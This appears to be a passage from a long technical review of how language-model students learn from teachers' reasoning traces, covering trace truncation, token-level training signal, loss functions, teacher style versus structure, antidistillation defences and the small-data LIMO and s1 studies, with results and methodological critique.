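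A Llama student with 3 billion parameters averaged 41.1% on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and a set of grade-school problems after training on full traces from a DeepSeek model. Training on the cut traces instead raised its average to 49.8% and shortened its responses from 4,967 tokens to 1,942. With traces from a large Qwen model, cutting the traces raised the average from 36.3% to 45.7%. Cuts made by a much smaller model, trained to imitate the editor, worked almost as well for Llama. The comparison leaves out Llama's score before training, so it doesn't show whether the cut traces improved the model or only harmed it less than the full traces did.

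A second student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gained about 2 points, mostly from two or three extra AMC problems. It wrote only about 500 tokens per response even after training on the full traces, which suggests that it had hardly learned to reason at length.

To check whether any shortening would help, the team cut a random amount from the end of each trace, with the same average length as the small model's cuts. Llama then scored 29.0%, far below its score with full traces, which shows that where a trace is cut matters. The result doesn't rule out an effect of output length, because random cuts often remove working that the answer depends on. The team acknowledges that fully separating the effects of cut position and length would take experiments that control for length.

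The conflict with Wang and colleagues' result may arise because the two teams cut the traces at different points. A trace cut once it has enough support for its answer may already contain a check, but one cut at the first correct answer usually won't. Such checks look useless in filtered training data, because the answer they follow is always right. But on a test, the student's first answer is often wrong, and a student that has learned to stop there can't recover. The students also differed. Wang and colleagues started with a reasoning model, while the small Llama model may have copied long endings without being able to use them.

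### A fifth of the tokens

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, looked at single tokens. In their version of distillation, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the reasoning itself and the teacher assesses each token. The training signal for token yₜ is

Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

Aₜ is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and training then raises the student's probability for that token. In 200 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, a fifth of the tokens accounted for about 80% of the total signal, measured by the size of Aₜ.

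The figure doesn't directly apply to students that imitate a teacher's traces. When a student writes its own trace, it mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. A competent teacher will also assign high probability to many of them, so we should expect a concentrated signal. A trace written by another model may contain many more tokens that the student rates as unlikely.

The study's division of tokens into "decision" and "evidence" tokens is more useful here. Decision tokens are those where the student is unsure what comes next, often words such as "therefore" or "wait". Evidence tokens are intermediate results that the student writes confidently although the teacher disagrees, such as a wrong substitution. The 4,170 words that steer the reasoning carried 1.62 times the average signal per token, while the 76,777 numbers, variables and other mathematical tokens carried 0.94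 times the average. In total, the mathematical tokens carried about eleven times as much signal as the steering words. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that content hardly matters, at least when the corrections concern the student's own mistakes.

Selecting tokens by the student's uncertainty captured 39.1% of the signal. Adding evidence tokens raised this to 75.8%, using about 36% of all tokens in total. Some of that increase is expected because the method favors tokens with a large gap between teacher and student, and the same gap defines the signal. Test scores are better evidence, and on six mathematics tests, training on the selected tokens beat training on all tokens by an average of 0.5 to 1.6 points across three teacher-student pairs.

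### Improbable tokens and the choice of loss

Even when a student trains on every token, the loss decides how much each one counts. Besides the usual −log p, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* also tested −p, which several recent studies had recommended. The difference between them is clearest from their slopes:

d(−log p)/dp = −1/p and d(−p)/dp = −1

But a model sets p only indirectly, by giving every possible token a raw score and converting the scores into probabilities. A small rise in one token's score raises that token's probability by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying by this factor gives the upward push on the score of the teacher's token, which is 1 − p for the usual loss and p(1 − p) for the alternative.

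| Probability of the teacher's token | Slope of −log p | Slope of −p | Push from −log p | Push from −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The usual loss produces a gradient nine times as large for the improbable token as for the probable one. The alternative produces equal gradients for both, but its gradient falls to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01, so the student hardly learns the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability.

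The team trained four students with each loss on three kinds of example, which were short solutions (426 tokens on average), the teacher's ordinary traces (1,337) and its long traces (9,062). The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, first for the −log p loss and then for the −p loss.

| Student | Short solutions | Ordinary traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
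| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

−p is far better with short solutions but worse for every student with long traces. Qwen2.5-7B even ends up below the 20.1% it scored before training. The team argues that surprising tokens in a short solution are mostly noise, such as an unusual choice of words, and that −p protects the student from it. In a long trace, by their account, many surprising tokens mark a change of direction, and a student that fails to learn them loses track of the reasoning. However, the short solutions came from a different source, so the difference in results may not be due to length alone. The team also did not tune the training settings separately for each loss.

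Response lengths only partly fit this explanation. After training on long traces with −p, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 29,192 tokens, compared with 13,817 with the usual loss, and Llama's also got longer. The team suggests that these students had not learned when to stop. But Qwen3-4B's responses got shorter, from 12,211 tokens with the usual loss to 6,176 with −p. Perhaps it failed to learn different tokens, the ones that start another check or attempt. Its scores are consistent with that, since with −p it did slightly better on the easier MATH problems but fell from 24.4% to 12.5% on the AIME.

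### Better lessons or shorter answers

All of these selection methods discard or ignore much of the trace with little loss, but they differ in what they keep. Chen and colleagues favour the beginning, while Wang and colleagues did slightly better by including some segments after the first correct answer. Wang and colleagues also found that their important segments were more predictable than the rest, which seems to conflict with the evidence that students need the improbable tokens. Both could be true, because a segment can be predictable on average and still depend on one or two surprising words. Those words don't have to be "wait" or "alternatively", since Li and colleagues' student lost little when they removed the sentences containing such keywords.

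Shorter answers probably explain part of the gains. Any training that prevents endless repetition lets more responses finish, which raises the score even if the student reasons no better. In the segment study, the 1.5-billion-parameter student gained 2.1 points with greedy decoding, where its responses shrank by about 3,000 tokens, and 0.8 points with sampling, where they shrank by about 650. The 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained also gained more with greedy decoding (2.4 points) than with sampling (0.3 points), but the third student gained about as much either way.

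Shortening responses does not by itself improve accuracy, though. Deleting segments made responses shorter and less accurate, and so did training Qwen3-4B on long traces with −p. To separate the two effects, researchers could count how many responses finish and compare accuracy on problems where both students finish. If the advantage disappeared on those problems, the selected parts would mainly have taught the student to stop in time.

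## The teacher's style and its closeness to the student's own

One explanation for why some traces make better training data than others is that a student model learns most from text close to what it would have written itself. If so, a trace that suits one student may not suit another. This explanation competes with those based on properties of the trace alone, such as correct answers, ordered steps and well-chosen segments.

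The usual measure of closeness is perplexity, which is a rescaled version of the training loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p is the probability the student gives each token before training. Lower perplexity means the text is closer to the student's own. Perplexity would be 1 if the student gave every token in the trace a probability of 1, and 4 if the token at every position were one of four that the student rated equally likely, with a probability of 1/4 each.

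A teacher's style that is close to the student's own might help because the weight updates can go toward learning the mathematics rather than the wording, and because the student can keep the habits with which it reasons best. A LessWrong post, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, argues for the second reason. It gives the example of Qwen models, which normally format their mathematics in LaTeX and markdown but stop doing so after training on the output of a Llama model that rarely does.

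*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) supports this account, reporting that a small student scored higher after training on its own solutions than on solutions with higher quality ratings. A model that rates text quality gave an average of 1.47 to the student's own solutions, 1.70 to solutions refined by a stronger model, and 1.88 to solutions that the stronger model wrote. After training, the student averaged 37.1% with its own solutions, 34.1% with the refined ones and 30.0% with the stronger model's. The training used a version of the loss that gives improbable tokens little weight, which may favour familiar text, but quality ratings were also a poor guide to the student's scores with the usual loss.

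### Wrong answers from a model, correct answers from people

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of a solution's closeness to the student's own style with the effect of its correctness. The team trained some base models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on correct solutions written by people, and others on solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger Google model. Gemma attempted each problem 64 times, and the team chose one attempt with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. For the MATH competition problems, this gave 7,500 human solutions, 5,809 Gemma solutions with correct answers and 6,076 with wrong answers. All of these are short worked solutions, not long chains of thought.

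The table gives the percentage of problems solved. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, and MBPP contains short programming tasks. The untrained model's score is the higher of its scores with four worked examples in the prompt and with none.

| Student | Test | Untrained | Human solutions | Model, correct | Model, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
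| Gemma-2-9B | MATH-500 | – | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 53 | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | – | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | – | 40 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | – | 28 | 47 | 45 |

Training on wrong model solutions worked better than training on correct human ones in every row except Qwen's on MATH-500. The model's text was also closer to the students' own. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a per-token loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the correct model solutions and 0.58 on the wrong ones.

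The gains on MATH-500 are less certain than they look. The team reports the best score each student reached during training, and this choice matters for Llama, whose average score was lower with wrong solutions (15%) than with human ones (17%). For Gemma-2-2B, five training runs gave averages of 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong ones and 22.3% with correct ones, and the scores for each set varied by less than a point between runs. Random variation between runs does not explain that order, but the 2.1-point gap between human and wrong solutions is only about ten problems, and another 500 problems might give a different result.

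The gaps of 11 and 20 points on GSM8K are far too large to be due to chance, but they may come from the model's fuller working rather than from its closeness to the student's style. GSM8K's human solutions are often two or three terse lines of arithmetic with calculator notes, and a student could gain from more detailed solutions whoever's style they resembled. Training on human solutions was also a weak baseline, since in three of the five rows with a score for the untrained student, it did no better than putting four examples in the prompt.

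Countdown, the number game, has no human-written solutions, so the team compared only correct and wrong model solutions. Students that had solved at most 16% of the puzzles before training solved 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. The same model wrote both sets, so closeness to the student's own style is unlikely to explain the difference.

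### Changing the wording, then changing the truth

If the wording of human solutions makes them poor training data, paraphrasing them should help. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Trained on the paraphrases, Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH-500 instead of 17%, and Gemma-2-9B scored 37% instead of 30%, higher than with the model's own correct solutions. On MBPP, paraphrasing the human programs raised scores by 5 to 18 points.

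However, the measured change in closeness was tiny. Perplexity fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 in loss per token, while the gap in starting loss between human and model solutions was 0.29. The team seems to have calculated the two measures differently, but on these figures paraphrasing closed about a tenth of the gap in closeness and half or more of the gap in accuracy. Something else probably helped too. In the team's printed example, the paraphrase ends with the exact answer sentence specified in the prompt, and the human solution does not.

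The same study also varied the correctness of the solutions while their closeness to the student's style stayed almost constant. The team asked the larger model for solutions with invented formulas at every step. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26. The team mixed such solutions with correct ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

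| Share of flawed solutions | Starting loss | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57 | 23 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 12 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 8 |

Accuracy fell by 15 points while the starting loss hardly moved, so closeness to the student's own style is not enough. The flawed solutions are also far worse than ordinary wrong-answer traces. Six of the ten ordinary wrong solutions the team read had only minor problems. Trained only on flawed solutions, Gemma-2-2B did worse than it had before training, even with no examples in the prompt (12%).

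### Direct and branching teachers

The traces in *Shape of Thought* are short, and a person wrote some of them. By contrast, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, by Li, Xi and colleagues (2026, not the Berkeley team behind the damaged traces), compares two reasoning models as teachers of long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each attempted the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. The team kept only correct traces and trained four students on each set with the same settings. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

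| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

All four students were more accurate with gpt-oss as the teacher than with R1, although they fitted the gpt-oss traces less well. Their training loss settled at about 0.6 per token on those traces and between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's. Longer training didn't close the accuracy gap, and neither did raising the output limit on the tests from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens.

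A language model then labelled the steps in the traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in gpt-oss's traces. R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. Qwen3-8B learned this pattern from R1's traces and sometimes proposed an approach that had already failed. Direct reasoning therefore transferred better than widely branching reasoning, at least for these two teachers.

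The two teachers differ in other ways besides how often they branch, so the team also compared traces from R1 alone, ranking them by the share of steps with words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half with the smallest share and 56.2% on the half with the largest. Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered its score to 54.5%, so the benefit did not come from discarding long traces. But training on the better half closed only 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap between R1 and gpt-oss, so more than half of gpt-oss's advantage must come from something else.

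The closeness account does not easily explain these results, because the more predictable traces were less useful for training. Low loss at the end of training does not establish closeness at the start, but R1's traces also had the lower loss before training. For a sample of words that steer the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's average loss at that point was 3.5 on R1's traces and 4.1 on gpt-oss's. R1's traces also contain more routine text, such as simple sums, which is easy for any student to predict. An average over all tokens therefore mixes closeness with repetition, and a long, repetitive trace can look close to a student without teaching it much.

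### Training on an imitated style

Another test of style is to have an ordinary model imitate a reasoning model. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, studied 17,000 successful traces and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" or "What if", which they call pivots, mark the moves between stages. In a prompt, they explained the stages and pivots to GPT-4o, which does not write long traces by itself, and told it to backtrack as much as possible. They then trained students of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 18,000 of its traces, and others on R1's traces for the same number of problems. Both sets had correct answers.

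Students trained on GPT-4o's imitated traces scored close to students trained on R1's traces and sometimes matched them. The 8-billion-parameter student more than tripled its AIME score with either teacher. Students also improved on their starting scores when the imitated traces led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

That conclusion depends on a broad definition of style that includes trace length and how often a trace backtracks. The prompt controlled structure as well as wording, because it set which stages a trace went through and when it pivoted to check its work or change course. GPT-4o also had to solve the problems, so the traces contained real mathematics. The main comparison doesn't include student models trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems. Including them would have shown how much the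 stages and pivots added.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on a small set of R1 traces and studied its word use. Before training, the model almost never used words like "wait" or "maybe". Afterwards it used them about as often as R1 does, and its average on the 2024 AIME had risen from 16.8% to 61.2%. Evidently, a teacher's style can be far from the student's own without preventing a large gain.

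The team then blocked the trained student from writing the most distinctive words, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but". Its AIME score fell to 50.3%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 93.8% to 91.7%. The student often expressed a change of course in other ways, in one case by switching to Chinese. By GPT-4o's count, it still tried a different approach 4.4 times per AIME response, down from 7.9. The words seem to help the student start a check or a new attempt, but the behaviour does not depend entirely on them. Some of the drop in scores may come from banning a word as common as "but".

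### Traces made to resist distillation

Research on stopping rivals from training on a company's traces also provides evidence about what students need. Ding and colleagues rewrote traces to remove self-talk and put conclusions before their reasons, while trying to keep all the information. A text-matching program found close matches in the rewritten traces for 91% of the original passages, and most people in a small survey judged the two versions about equally informative.

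Students still learned much less from the rewritten traces. Rewriting one set of 17,000 traces lowered five students' average scores on four tests by 6.1 to 11.1 points. The 14-billion-parameter student lost the most, falling from 60.8% to 49.8%. More data did not make up for the loss, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 rewritten traces and 49.9% after training on 17,000 originals from another dataset.

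Ding and colleagues also found that students give low probability to words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and that these words stay less predictable than average throughout training. Removing them should therefore bring a trace closer to the student, which would help if closeness were all that mattered. The rewriting also put conclusions before their reasons, which probably moves a trace further from the student, because a conclusion is harder to predict before its reasons than after them. The team made both changes at once, so we cannot tell from the scores what effect each one had.

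Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, leave the finished trace alone and change the teacher's style as it writes. They recorded the average internal activity of their teacher, Gemma-3-12B, while it answered in a chosen style, and subtracted the average for its normal answers. They then added the resulting direction v, scaled to length 1, to the teacher's activity x at each token:

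x′ = x + α‖x‖v

The number α sets the strength of the change. The team used four styles. "Jargon" is dense and technical, and "scratchpad" is informal thinking aloud without backtracking. "Distractor" includes a detour into an irrelevant problem, and "dead-end" includes a wrong path that is later corrected.

When the teacher used an even mixture of the four altered styles, its accuracy changed little, but three of the four students lost roughly 9% to 11% on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the losses ranged from about 6% to 12%. Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost only 6% to 7% on each. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice tests. The defence had little effect when half of the responses or fewer were in the altered styles.

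The largest losses came from styles that change the structure of the reasoning as well as its wording, by adding irrelevant steps, adding wrong turns or forbidding backtracking. "Distractor" lowered one student's GSM8K score by up to 32%, although the teacher was most accurate in that style. "Dead-end" caused the largest drop on MATH-500, except for the Llama student, whose score fell most with "scratchpad". "Jargon" comes closest to changing style alone.

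The best evidence about wording comes from the team's attempt to defeat their own defence. They had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite the altered traces in a plain, consistent tone, dropping anything irrelevant but keeping the facts and the order of the steps. The traces became easy to learn from again, especially those that had been in the "distractor", "dead-end" and "jargon" styles. This suggests that wording was the obstacle in the "jargon" traces. But the team noticed that the rewriter sometimes changed the reasoning too, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of wording.

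Wording and reasoning were also hard to separate in *The Distillation Game* (2026). The paper examines a defence that removes most hesitation, backtracking and repetition from reasoning traces. In one problem, the normal trace first finds a general formula for a function, while the defended trace substitutes two numbers and gets the required value directly. Both traces are correct, but a student model would learn a different method from each.

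### Copying length without copying effort

A student can also copy how much a teacher writes without learning when to write more. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked for this by comparing trace lengths with the time people take to solve the same problems. The first Chinese idiom in the title refers to a person who copied the way people walked in Handan and forgot how to walk. The problems covered arithmetic, formal logic, relations between things and everyday judgements of cause. For each model, the team calculated

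r = correlation( log trace length, log human time )

A high r means that the model writes more on the problems that take people longer. r averaged 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the six students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families averaged 0.53, so distillation seems to have weakened the correlation. The students were still more accurate than those models, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

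DeepSeek started most of its students from base versions, so comparing them with the instruction-tuned models is not quite a before-and-after test. The team also measured length differently, counting only the thinking part for the students but the whole response for the instruction-tuned models. Neither problem affects the difference between R1 and its students, although that comparison depends on a single teacher.

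Hu, Peng and colleagues explain the loss by a "linear inflation law", under which students multiply their former response length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. A constant multiplier can't fully explain the loss, because log(kC) = log k + log C, so multiplying every length C by the same number k adds the same amount to every log length and leaves the correlation unchanged. For the correlation to fall, the students must have lengthened some responses more than others in a way that did not follow human difficulty. The figure of 2.44 comes from a comparison of tokens per correct answer, which gives little information about individual problems.

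Distilled students still respond to difficulty to some extent. The student in the 920-trace experiment by Hu, Lu and colleagues averaged 4,239 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,975 on the harder 2024 AIME. Such students seem to lose the ability to adjust length finely among fairly easy problems. The usual training loss might explain this, since it rewards a student for continuing a trace as the teacher did but not for judging whether more thought would be worthwhile.

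### Can either account explain the other's evidence?

Closeness can explain part of the harm from shuffling. A shuffled step refers to results that have not appeared yet, which makes it harder for the student to predict from the preceding text. But this explanation counts logical order as part of closeness, so the two accounts no longer conflict. If closeness means only familiar words and phrases, shuffling should do no harm, because it keeps almost all of them.

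The random digits are harder to explain by closeness, which predicts that traces further from the student's own writing do more harm. If a student gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, a right digit adds 0.1 to the loss and a wrong one adds 4.5. With 70% of digits randomised, 63% are wrong, and the average loss per digit rises from 0.1 to about 2.9. Shuffling the steps leaves the arithmetic within each one intact and raises the loss mainly where one step meets another. The digit traces are therefore probably further from the student's own writing than the shuffled ones, yet they did less harm in the Berkeley experiments.

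Structure can explain why moving conclusions or adding distractions hurts, and perhaps why removing "Wait" does, if the word helps a student begin a check. It cannot easily explain why Gemma-2-9B learned more from a paraphrase with the same steps, or why plain wording undid the harm from jargon. Style and structure therefore each explain results that the other does not. Neither explains the results from the invented formulas, which kept a familiar style and an orderly layout but taught false mathematics.

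An experiment could separate the effect of closeness from that of structure. Researchers would make two versions of the same set of correct traces. The first would keep the steps in order but use wording that the student is unlikely to produce. The second would put the steps out of order but use wording that the student is likely to produce. They would adjust the wording until the untrained student gave both versions the same average probability per token, and keep the problems, length and final solutions the same. The two versions should train the student equally well if closeness is what matters, but the ordered version should work better if structure matters. A third version, with ordered steps and familiar wording, would show how much familiar wording helps when the steps are in order.

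The test would also need students from two families. Traces reworded in Qwen's style should help a Qwen student more than a Llama student, and traces in Llama's style should do the reverse. If both students scored higher with the same version, its advantage would come from clearer writing rather than closeness to either student. The results of Chandra and colleagues give some reason to expect that outcome, because Gemma's solutions to the grade-school problems raised the Llama student's score by 19 or 20 points over human solutions, but the Gemma student's by only 9 to 11.

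## What a few hundred chosen examples can do

The idea that a student model might need very few reasoning traces came from work on chatbots. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. It learned to follow instructions well, even on tasks unlike those in its training set. They named the model LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment", where alignment means getting a model to answer in the way users want. Their explanation, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, was that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to show it what a good answer looks like.

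It was unclear whether this would hold for mathematics. A few examples might teach a model the manner of a helpful answer, but a competition problem can take dozens of steps that all have to be right. Researchers had usually trained models to solve such problems on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. In early 2025, two teams tried using about a thousand.

### How LIMO's examples were chosen

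In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a few hundred examples are enough if the model already has the necessary mathematics from pretraining and the examples show the process of solving a problem in enough detail to teach it to think at length. They call this the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis.

The team began with tens of millions of problems. A small mathematics model that writes short solutions tried each one up to four times, and the team dropped every problem it solved. The 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces then attempted each remaining problem 32 times. The team kept only the problems it solved once, twice or three times, which left 2,125 very hard ones.

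Three reasoning models (R1, the same DeepSeek student and QwQ-32B) wrote several solutions to each of these, and a simple program scored the solutions. Length counted for 30% of the score. The rest depended on how often certain words appeared relative to the length, with 20% for words such as "check" and "verify", 25% for tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% for connectives such as "therefore". The team took the best-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the problems by that score, and kept the top 800. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 15 passes.

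The 800 examples are a revised set. The team's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), lists a first release of 817 examples in February 2025 and a second in July. The student trained on the second set scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME and 95.6% on MATH-500, up from 57.1% and 94.8% for the student trained on the first. The table compares the second student with others the team trained from the same starting model.

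| Training set | Examples | Kind of example | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 64.0 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | Short solutions | 6.5 | 59.2 | 40.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Long traces from R1 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| LIMO | 800 | Long traces | 63.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 |

### The comparison behind "less is more"

In their abstract, Ye and colleagues compare LIMO's scores with 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH-500 for earlier fine-tuned models, and note that LIMO used 1% of the training data. Those two scores belong to the student trained on 100,000 short NuminaMath solutions. That training left the student well below the starting model, and Li and colleagues had seen the same kind of damage from short NuminaMath solutions. LIMO's examples also differ from these in length, kind, difficulty and who wrote them, so the comparison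 provides very little evidence about the effect of quantity.

OpenThoughts is a much fairer comparison, because its 114,000 examples are long traces from R1. LIMO still scores 13 points higher on AIME and 15 points higher on MATH-500. The LIMO paper attributes the gap to unfocused problem selection in the larger set. That set also covers programming, science and puzzles, so many of its examples were not training for these tests.

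However, OpenThinker-32B, which the OpenThoughts team trained on the same data, scored 66.0% on the 2024 AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, according to a table in Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*. The two students trained on this dataset differ by 16 points on AIME, which is more than LIMO's lead over the weaker one. The difference must come from the training settings, the evaluation or both. Compared with OpenThinker-32B, LIMO is slightly behind on AIME and still ahead on MATH-500.

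The 2025 AIME took place after the first LIMO release, so its problems cannot have leaked into the training set. The first LIMO student scored 44.6% on it in its team's own evaluation and 49.3% in Shen and colleagues' table. The same table gives 53.3% for OpenThinker-32B and 55.9% for DeepSeek's student with 800,000 examples. These gaps are only a problem or two, but both favour more data. On this evidence, 800 long traces do about as well as 114,000, but there is no good sign that they do better.

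### LIMO's tests of quality, difficulty and size

Ye and colleagues also varied one property of their examples at a time. To test the effect of trace quality, they took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels by score, and trained a student on each level. Students scored lower on both AIME and MATH-500 with each step down in level.

In an earlier version of the study, students trained on the bottom two levels wrote 230 and 445 tokens per response on average, while students trained on the top three wrote between 4,700 and 5,300. The bottom levels evidently consisted of short solutions, so much of the gap between the best and worst levels again reflects the difference between short and long solutions. The differences among the top three levels are better evidence about quality, although a score based on length and word counts is a crude measure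 of it.

To test the effect of difficulty, the team had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems: easy ones from the MATH collection, harder ones from the same collection, and past AIME problems. The student trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on the 2024 AIME, 16 points higher than the one trained on the easy set. The gain could be due to the harder problems, their longer solutions, or the fact that they came from the same competition as the test. The AIME set also brought the student to 91.2% on MATH-500, so its benefit went beyond one competition.

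The experiment on training set size fits the paper's title least well. The team ranked all 2,125 problems by the score of their best solution and trained student models on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The best support for the hypothesis is that the first 400 examples account for most of the gain. The team also describes an early plateau after 800 examples. The MATH-500 score does level off there, probably because so few of its problems are left to solve, but the AIME score rises by another 6.3 points between 800 and 2,000, slightly more than between 400 and 800. The added examples were the lowest-scored ones, so they should have been the least useful. Six points are only two AIME problems, and the larger sets also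 got more weight updates because every student made the same number of passes through its data, but the largest set still produced the highest AIME score.

### s1 and its 1,000 questions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *s1*, a few days before LIMO. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics with some science, law and logic, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a trace for each. They then cut the set to 1,000 questions in three stages.

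The team first filtered for quality. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581 questions, and the team set aside 384 from sources they trusted for direct inclusion. To filter for difficulty, they had two Qwen models, one of them the future student, try every question and removed any that either could solve, which left 24,496. For diversity, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the questions by field, then repeatedly picked a field at random and a question from it, favoring long traces. They did not filter for correct answers, and only 53.6% of the chosen traces are correct.

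Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, called s1K, took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The same starting model scored 16.5% on AIME in the LIMO study, so the gains in the two studies are hard to compare. The team raised the AIME score to 56.7% by making the student reason for longer at test time. When it was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", which sometimes led it to find an error.

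Unlike Ye and colleagues, this team compared its chosen examples with other selections from the same pool and with the whole pool. The table gives each score and a 95% interval for its difference from the s1K score. A student that had not finished after about 30,000 tokens had to give its best guess.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
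| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to +2.5) |
| 1,000 spread evenly over fields | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to +0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to +5.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to +20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to +2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to +8.6) |

Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, and training on s1K took 7. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the other 58,000 examples bring no substantial gain. The scores are close, but the AIME interval for the full set runs from 13 points worse than s1K to 20 points better, which would be six more problems out of 30. The AIME results therefore don't rule out a substantial gain. The MATH-500 interval is much narrower and does rule out a large gain on that benchmark. The team leaves open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's student.

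The s1K student beats the student trained on randomly selected examples by 13.3 points on AIME, or four problems. Suppose it solved everything the other student solved and four problems more. If the two were equally good, the same student would solve all four of the problems on which they differed one time in eight by chance. On the two larger tests, the intervals for the difference between them reach zero. s1K is therefore probably better than a random thousand examples, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain, and each result comes from a single attempt at each problem.

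### Twenty traces

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, an Nvidia-led study, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how few examples would be enough. They had QwQ-32B-Preview solve 50 problems taken at random from an online forum for competition mathematics, then trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on 10 to 50 of the traces, which averaged about 3,500 tokens. They tested the training with 64 attempts at each of 256 problems from two hard competitions.

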